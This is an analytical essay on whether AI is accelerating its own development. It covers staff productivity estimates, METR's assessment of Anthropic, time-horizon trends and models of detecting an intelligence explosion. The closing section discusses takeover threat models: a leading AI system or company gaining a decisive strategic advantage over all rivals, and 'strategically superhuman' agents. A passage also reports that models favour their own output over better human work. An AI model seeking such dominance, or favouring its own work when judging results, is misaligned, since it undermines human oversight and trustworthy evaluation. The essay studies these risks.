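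Progress doesn't speed up in proportion to researchers' productivity, because research also needs compute. Estimates differ widely on how large a gain in Anthropic's staff output would double the pace. Kwa, using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, puts it at about 3.5-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses fivefold. Anthropic has said it would take roughly ten times the gain it observes, or about fortyfold if the staff's own estimate is right. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this and thinks a fortyfold gain would much more than double the pace.

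The table shows what each view implies, on the assumption that the pace rises as a fixed power of staff output.

| Gain in output needed to double the pace | Pace if staff produce 2.5 times as much | Pace if staff produce 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 5-fold | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 40-fold | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

The disagreement about how output affects the pace of progress matters more here than the one about output itself. Someone who accepts the staff's fourfold figure for output could still believe that Anthropic's progress has more than doubled in speed or that it is 30% faster.

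### Has the pace changed?

One way to avoid this problem is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

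Much of this rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

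METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, an 80% share means that AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, AI alone has made it about 1.3 times as fast.

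Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, but the difference between that and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold,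 although METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

METR's estimate covers only tasks with a clear specification, but news reports made the result sound broader. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A doubled pace also does not show that Anthropic has crossed the acceleration threshold, because the pace might stay at its new level. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

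Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that, according to the model's documentation, it did not reach Google DeepMind's warning level for either automating or accelerating AI research.

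A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements are compatible. Suppose a company's index rose by 10 points last year but would have risen by only 8 this year without AI, because good ideas are getting harder to find. If AI adds 2 points, it is responsible for a fifth of this year's progress, but the pace hasn't changed. The October report is better evidence about pace because it compares progress over time, while Kavukcuoglu's remark is only about what contributed to recent gains.

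One of the two companies may use AI more effectively in its research than the other, but they also measure different things. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all research and development work, while Google DeepMind's 88% is a share of code changes, and each company has its own index of capability. It is reasonable to believe that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, probably by less than a factor of two if we give the lower estimates some weight. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion about the whole industry.

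### Can AI choose the right experiments?

In the calculation of days per idea, the largest gains came from making better decisions about experiments and learning more from each run. People in AI often call this skill research taste, and Anthropic says humans are still better at it.

Anthropic tried to measure whether AI models could choose better next steps than its researchers, using records of the researchers' work with Claude. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only what had happened up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

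These moments were chosen because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers take a wrong turn in one decision out of ten, a model with these two success rates would improve on about 24% of their decisions. It would be a useful adviser but a poor replacement for the researchers.

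*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the skill more directly, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed each experiment and drew conclusions from it, while the same coding agent ran the experiments every time, so a model could not do better just by writing better code. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in 2026, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as those best attempts.

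This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That is a tenfold gain over ten months, so the best models of December 2025 would have been only about a quarter as efficient as the best experts. The result matters to the dispute about compute bottlenecks because a laboratory whose AI needs 2.3 times less compute to reach the same finding can learn as much as if it had 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. If the trend continued, better choices could make up for a fixed supply of compute for some time. But eight tasks are a small sample, and Jaffe and Sherburn had already decided which problems were worth solving.

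AI agents can now run a whole research project of bounded scope. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

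Models do much worse at research work without such a score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

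The models' mistakes in the research tasks are more informative than their scores. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This preference would be a serious problem in a system meant to improve itself, because the system would have to recognise which of several proposed changes was best.

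### Superhuman results where answers can be checked

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when somebody can check the answer. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the blogger djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. AI did more than find counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

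One of the new results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class called NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also supplied a version that the proof checker Lean can verify.

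Such results are superhuman by any ordinary standard, since the best human mathematicians had tried and failed to get them. At least in mathematics, they answer the older objection that AI can only recombine what people already know. They also weaken any argument that only humans can do AI research because it takes originality.

But solving a famous problem doesn't necessarily speed up AI research. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and computer scientists had long assumed that the number of steps must grow essentially as the square of the list's length. The new method overturns that assumption by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, but for a list of a billion numbers it saves less than 2%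 of the steps, even before counting any overhead.

Checking also takes effort after a release. Li and colleagues describe a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October, many with proofs in Lean. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. A mathematician can find such an error by reading the proof, but a laboratory may need a training run that takes months to find out whether a new training method works at full scale.

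Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The mathematics results and Epoch AI's test fit this description well. Epoch AI also analyzed whether capabilities have accelerated, and found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and so use them for training. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it would end in superintelligence.

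Some results in AI research are easy for a program to measure, such as whether a change makes training faster. On Anthropic's standard test, in which a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI system, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so nobody should expect a 52-fold gain in real training. It is harder for a program to measure whether a research direction will still look promising in a year, or whether a model that scores better is also more trustworthy.

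*TasteVal* is the best evidence that the gap is narrower in AI research than elsewhere, because choosing experiments takes judgement and AI did it better than the experts. But the experiments gave the models regular feedback, which Epoch AI's tasks often did not. Whether skill at work with regular feedback carries over to work without it is probably the most important open question about automating research.

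### How near is the automation threshold?

Current systems are below the automation threshold, because no company that has published figures has AI doing essentially all of its AI research. They are much closer for some kinds of work than for others. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028.

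OpenAI's records show that people still do high-level planning and help agents with longer tasks. High-level planning made up only a minimal part of the agents' output between January and August 2026, even as researchers gave them more of every kind of work. Over the last six months of the data, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

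People are therefore mainly left with choosing which problems to work on, deciding which results to trust, recognising dead ends, and steering or reviewing long pieces of work. This list appears to be getting shorter. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks its staff give it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, another copy of Claude decides what counts as a success, and Epoch AI found that models favour their own work, so there is reason to be cautious about that figure.

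Extrapolating from such figures is unreliable. The share of work that Anthropic's AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. An S-shaped curve through those two points reaches 92% in January 2027, but a curve that levels off at a third would fit them equally well. The remaining work is also likely to be the hardest to hand over to AI.

Progress in AI could speed up a great deal before AI does all of the research. Anthropic argues that most advances come from trying many small improvements, which Claude is already good at, and that setting the direction is less than a tenth of the work. If setting the direction were 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go 20 times as fast with people still making every major decision. But this would require AI to eliminate the wait for training runs too. If the runs took up half of the original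 time and AI couldn't shorten them, as in the example of the 100-day project, research could be at most twice as fast.

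## Do capability trends show a threshold being approached?

If AI systems were starting to speed up their own improvement, a chart of their capabilities over time should eventually bend upwards. Researchers who have fitted curves to such charts disagree about whether they bend upwards, downwards or not at all. Even a clear upward bend would be weak evidence about the acceleration threshold, because human work and rising investment have produced most of the growth so far.

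### Langley's curve fits

Langley, whose theorem derives a single dominant agent from a growth law, also compared that law with data up to 13 May 2026. The method is to take the logarithm of capability and fit a quadratic curve to it:

log A = a + bt + kt²

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so k is zero. Growth is faster than exponential if k is positive and slower if k is negative. In the growth equation dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), the proportional growth rate g changes at a rate of εg², so k has the same sign as ε.

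For the compute behind 26 AI models, Langley's estimate of k is +0.005, with an interval from −0.008 to +0.019. Growth was close to exponential, and the data are consistent with either a slight acceleration or a slight slowdown. Langley also fitted scores on five benchmarks and described the curvature of two as significantly negative. For one of these, SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix bugs in real software, the interval extends to +0.001. Because that interval includes zero, the result is not significant by the usual standard.

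Neither compute growth nor benchmark scores are well suited to showing whether AI is approaching the threshold. Companies buy compute, so its growth reflects budgets and chip prices more than what AI can do. Benchmark scores flatten as they approach their maximum.

A better measure of capability wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that people did most of the research. In Jones's equation, if research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at r times that rate, where r is the returns ratio. Suppose effort doubles every year. Efficiency then grows 1.6-fold a year if r is 0.7 and 2.6-fold a year if r is 1.4. Both cases are straight lines on Langley's plot, where the curvature k is zero for every r. But if AI took over all the research and compute stayed fixed, progress would slow down in the first case and accelerate in the second.

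An upward bend would be just as ambiguous, because progress could become faster than exponential without any help from AI if investors increased their spending at a rising rate. Langley's k therefore doesn't measure ε after automation, which is the value the singleton argument depends on.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known capability trend uses a measure with no built-in maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes with 50% success. A system that succeeds at half of the tasks that take experts two hours has a two-hour horizon, however long the system itself takes.

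To estimate a horizon, METR has each system attempt each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the time humans take, so the odds of success fall by a constant factor whenever that time doubles. If the odds halve with each doubling, a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only 30 minutes.

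METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

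METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and, according to The Decoder, put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Going from 110 minutes to 16 hours in 11 months means doubling every three and a half months. Across the confidence interval, the doubling time ranges from about two to five months. Even five months is faster than the long-run trend, although this compares only two systems, which METR measured on slightly different sets of tasks.

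METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because only five of its current 228 tasks take people that long or longer. METR's chart stopped with Mythos in May 2026. Anthropic handed much more of its research to AI between March and August, so the chart ends just as AI's work on research might have begun to affect AI progress.

### Has the curve already begun to flatten?

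In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data were as compatible with growth that levels off as with exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. METR had reported that the steepest point of such a curve, after which growth slows, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it in the past, at 6 June 2025.

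Later results did not bear out this curve. A sigmoid is steepest at half its final height. The fit put that point in mid-2025, when the best systems had horizons of about two hours, so it implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. Mythos Preview exceeded that ceiling about a month after the paper came out. Even the lower end of its interval is 8.5 hours. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, but their own curve proved more fragile. They had said that it was not a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

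The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential had one of 340, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison can't show which curve describes the trend better because, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, the two were optimised for different things. METR fitted its line to logarithms, so equal percentage errors count equally. Measuring error in minutes gives early systems almost no weight. A 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the sum of squares, while guessing eight minutes for a system with a four-minute horizon adds only 16.

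Ge and colleagues' second model treats a system's horizon as the ability of the underlying language model multiplied by the gain from training it to reason step by step before it answers. Each part follows its own sigmoid. In their fit, the underlying ability grew fastest in November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the gain from reasoning would grow fastest in June 2026. They also prove that when several sigmoids reach their steepest points one after another, their product keeps growing at a gradually falling percentage rate until the last has passed its steepest point, and then levels off.

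On this account, doubling has been faster since 2024 because people invented a new technique, and rapid growth will last only as long as new techniques keep arriving. METR's chart ended a few weeks before the June 2026 date, so it can't test the prediction. If the account is right, self-improvement would accelerate progress by making breakthroughs more frequent or larger, and either change would be hard to detect in a smooth chart of the best system's horizon.

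### Problems with measuring in human time

METR's method assumes that doubling the time a task takes people always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in October with METR's results for 26 AI systems. They let the relationship between human time and difficulty take any rising shape, and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

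Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method on all 12 of the scores they used. Their correction changes the estimates most for six systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and barely changes them for the strongest systems. They do not challenge the exponential trend.

The flat stretch shows how the trend could bend without a change in the pace of AI progress. A system that improved steadily would pass through the flat stretch quickly, so its horizon would grow quickly and then slow down again. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may include more stretches that are unusually flat or steep. If METR added tasks that take people a month and horizons suddenly jumped, AI progress might have sped up, or month-long tasks might be little harder for AI than week-long ones.

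They also found that an AI system tends to get the same result each time it attempts a given task. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A system with a two-hour horizon can therefore do some two-hour tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. The tasks it hardly ever completes matter more for the automation threshold, because people still have to do them, and a 50% horizon doesn't show which tasks those are.

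The human times are rough as well. Software engineers usually attempted each task about four times, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relationship between the two in tasks about understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically useful work.

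Very long horizons would be hard to interpret even with enough tasks to measure them. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. High reliability is also hard to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

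The trend is still useful for forecasting. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. Starting from March 2026, the horizon would reach a month in early 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in early 2027 if it doubled every three and a half. Systems that could complete half of all month-long software tasks would change AI research a great deal. But nobody has shown that any particular horizon corresponds to the automation threshold, and we can't infer from the date the horizon reaches a month whether progress will speed up afterwards.

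### The same progress on different scales

All these fits also depend on how one assigns numbers to capability. Ord argues that people could agree on how to rank AI systems from weakest to strongest and still disagree about how far apart the systems are. The table shows an invented case in which a system scores 30%, 60% and 90% on a benchmark in three successive years.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Growth looks |
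|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 30 | 60 | 90 | linear |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 | slower than linear |
| Odds of a correct answer | 0.43 | 1.5 | 9 | faster than exponential |

The odds rise 3.5-fold in the first interval and sixfold in the second, so Langley's test would give a positive k if applied to the odds but a negative k if applied to the percentages from the same results.

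Nguyen and Fithian's main model of METR's data gives each system an ability score based on its results across all the tasks. With suitable units, these scores almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's time horizons, so progress that is exponential in hours is roughly linear in ability. The fact that human time is easier to understand is no reason to think AI would feed back into its own development on that scale.

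Some conclusions depend less on the scale. If a quantity goes to infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm, so Ord shows that the test for singular growth gives the same result for both. The test for faster-than-exponential growth can give different results for a quantity and its logarithm. A sudden change of pace is also fairly robust, because a curve that suddenly becomes twice as steep does so on any smooth scale. METR's finding that capability scores at Anthropic have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is therefore better evidence of a change than a slight curvature over many years. But this comparison uses averages over long periods, so it depends partly on whether a point represents as large a gain at the top of the index as lower down.

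Even an infinite time horizon might not indicate superintelligence. Ord compares the time horizon with the average time between mistakes. An infinite horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's collection. Such a system might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another system might do harder tasks with much less compute. The horizon measures how long tasks are, so it could rise without shortening the generation time.

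Ord adds that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and that performance on other problems may level off. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which fits this concern. A narrow index could therefore accelerate sharply while a broader one did not. To track progress toward the acceleration threshold, an index would need to cover the skills that AI research uses, which neither a software test nor an average over every subject does.

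### What a measured speed-up can't settle

Ord argues that even if researchers solved the problem of scale and found that each gain in capability was speeding up the next, they could not confirm or rule out a coming explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve. Singular growth depends on returns at every level of capability up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels that AI has already passed. Stronger returns later can make up for weak returns over one range, and strong returns can run out.

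He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow a curve of about e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise about 1,300-fold in a year and keep accelerating, but it would never reach infinity. An economist who assumed a power law, as most models of self-improvement do, would predict from the first three months that the measure would become infinite at a definite date.

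Such a prediction failed for world population. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data, and the curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite a month before that date. Growth had accelerated for most of the period, but the conditions that caused the acceleration changed.

Systems with identical returns can also grow differently if their delays differ. Li and colleagues study a version of Jones's equation in which AI researchers benefit from an improvement only after a fixed delay. With any delay, capability never becomes infinite, however large r is, which agrees with Ord's result on generation time. If r is 1.39 and the delay is three months, the logarithm of capability still eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. That would be an explosion in practice, so the finding weakens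 predictions of a date when capability becomes infinite more than it weakens worries about rapid progress.

Ord counts accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion and slowing returns as some evidence against one. He also wants AI companies to report how long their rounds of improvement take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Near the border between slowing and accelerating growth, small differences in returns lead to very different futures, and current measurements of capability are too noisy to detect those differences.

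### How long would an explosion take to detect?

Li and colleagues calculated how much data an observer would need in an unusually favourable case. In their model, AI progresses through separate improvements, each of which multiplies capability by the same factor, 1 + h, and arrives after a random wait. The average wait stays constant if growth is exponential and gets shorter after every improvement if ε is positive.

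If ε is 0.39, the value from Chan and colleagues' central estimates, and each improvement is 10%, then each wait is on average 3.6% shorter than the one before. But the standard deviation of the waits is as large as their average, so a run of short waits early on could easily be luck.

The observer watches n improvements and then decides once whether growth is exponential or accelerating. For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

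n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h).

Here ln is the natural logarithm and z depends on how often the observer may be wrong. If the chances of a false alarm and of a miss must each be at most 5%, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19. For improvements of 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372, which makes the second factor 8.98. Their product is about 29 improvements. For improvements of 1%, the formula gives about 129.

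Li and colleagues also computed the exact minimums, 30 and 130. The table also shows how much capability has grown by then, and their timing estimates if progress starts at a rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Growth in capability by then | Average time to the decision | Average time left before capability becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
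| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the explosion is still ahead if progress comes in many small steps, but gets the evidence almost too late to use it if progress comes in a few large ones. When each step is a 10% improvement, progress is already three times as fast as at the start by the time the observer can be reasonably sure that it is accelerating.

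A real observer would do worse than the one in the model, who sees every improvement and exactly when it arrives, and knows both the initial pace and how strong any acceleration would be. In the model, any acceleration also begins when the observation does. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that an observer who also had to estimate the initial pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, or nearly 50 improvements of 10% each. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would guarantee a low error rate.

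The value of ε matters too. With λ at a more plausible 0.6 and the same r, ε would be 0.17. Under the formula, even the ideal observer would need to see about 50 improvements of 10% before deciding, and capability would have grown nearly 120-fold by then.

The public sees much less than the ideal observer. The 15 leading models in Ge and colleagues' data came out over almost seven years, and each combined many separate improvements. Li and colleagues show that a coarser version of the same record can never give a better test than the full one. AI companies might notice an acceleration sooner because they have evidence that the model leaves out, such as what their agents do and how much compute each experiment uses. Everyone else would expect to see a straight line on a chart of released models both early in an explosion and without one.

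Even an observer who knew that an explosion had begun could not predict precisely how long it would take. In the model, if each improvement doubles capability and ε is 0.39, capability becomes infinite after 19 months on average, with the middle 90% of outcomes between about 10 and 32 months. The relative uncertainty doesn't shrink as that date approaches. At any moment, the time left averages 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times.

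Uncertainty about r widens the range much further. Li and colleagues chose a distribution to match one published interval for r, 0.73 to 2.09, which gave a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to infinity in the version of the model without random waits is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The long times come from values of r barely above 1, for which growth would look exponential for years. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts, because no data support the choice of distribution.

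Li and colleagues also use the model to work out when a government or company would have to start preparing. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes a year to put in place has to begin while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double. Chan and colleagues' projection starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. On those numbers, a response that waited for the first sign of acceleration would start too late.

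## If one system crossed first, would it come to dominate?

If one company's AI crossed the acceleration threshold first, the company's progress would speed up, but the growth models can't show whether it could then overcome all its rivals combined. That depends on how strong the rivals are, how well they can defend themselves and how soon they reach the same level.

### Why no capability score marks the dominance threshold

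Researchers could in principle find the acceleration threshold by studying one laboratory, but to find the dominance threshold they would have to study everyone else too. A system that could break into any computer running today's software would give its owner a huge advantage if nobody else had a similar system. If rivals had used similar systems a month earlier to repair their software, the advantage would be small, even though the system's test scores would be the same.

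Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on whether its holder would use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity, which a terrorist group might use but a democratic government would not. The essay's definition therefore requires willingness as well as ability, while Bostrom's requires only ability. Under the essay's definition, the holder must be able, alone and with plausible political support, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

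The difference mattered in the early Cold War. For several years only the United States had atomic weapons and a practical way to deliver them, and some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. Eisenhower objected to the number of deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The United States may have had a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, but not in the essay's.

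### The case that a leader could dominate

Bostrom's case rests largely on speed. If takeoff lasted hours or days, the first project would probably finish before the second began, and it might then have technologies that its rivals would otherwise need decades to develop. But Bostrom wrote before large language models. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that these models take a long time to train, so takeoff would more likely last months or years, with several projects taking off at once.

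Another argument is about which abilities a system would need to dominate. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategy. They would have the skills of top executives, generals and statesmen, such as predicting what people will do, persuading them, and gathering resources for plans that take years. They could still be worse than humans at many other things. For example, an agent that couldn't solve a Rubik's Cube with its own hands could pay somebody to do it.

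If this is right, the dominance threshold could come well before or well after the automation threshold. A fast AI research loop gives a system little practice with people, who respond much more slowly than code runs. The post accepts that a system might become superhuman at improving AI without becoming superhuman at strategy, though it calls this implausible. Current AI gives some reason to take the possibility more seriously, because it has improved fastest where developers can check answers automatically, and nobody can check a five-year political plan that way.

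The best-known argument that one system could dominate without a sudden takeoff comes from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who made it in 2019 and later restated it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He thinks a 30-year technological lead over everyone else would plausibly have been enough to take over the world since the Industrial Revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, the same advantage would take a lead of only about four months to three years. Companies often have leads that long, and Kokotajlo argued that one might keep its lead for a few years by keeping its discoveries secret.

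In the review, Kokotajlo says this argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the first car's lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks sharply in time. The wind represents public research, which in this example supplies 90% of the leader's new ideas. Keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

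Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible if progress was concentrated enough. He thought a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get one. It could lengthen its lead by lobbying for rules that hold back competitors, and its reputation would help it attract talent and investment.

### What a four-month lead is worth

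The distinction between ideas and time matters a lot for a real lead. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI then makes research ten times as fast.

| | Leader's advantage, in months of progress at today's pace | Time the rival needs to get to where the leader is |
|---|---|---|
| Both work at today's pace | 4 | 4 months |
| Both speed up tenfold on the same day | 4 | 12 days |
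| Each speeds up tenfold on reaching the same level of capability | 40 | 4 months |

The second row applies if everyone gets the tools behind the speed-up at once, for example because the leader sells them. In the third row, each company has to develop the tools itself. The leader does 40 months' worth of research in the four months before its rival speeds up, and keeps that advantage as long as both continue at the faster pace. For comparison, the best public model 40 months before December 2026 was the original GPT-4.

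Actual companies fall between these two cases. OpenAI's researchers apparently used GPT-6 Astra for weeks before the company released it to customers. The tenfold pace is also a projection. If progress only doubles in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the leader's advantage stays at four months of today's progress in the second case and grows to eight in the third.

By Kokotajlo's original measure, a four-month lead would be enough to dominate only at the top of his range, where progress is 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution and four months would correspond to a 33-year lead in that period. If progress were only ten times as fast, four months would correspond to three years and four months, and historically a lead of that length has not let anyone conquer the world.

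### How far ahead are the leaders?

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. It found that between January and May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones and eight points lower on its capabilities index. The average lag from 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

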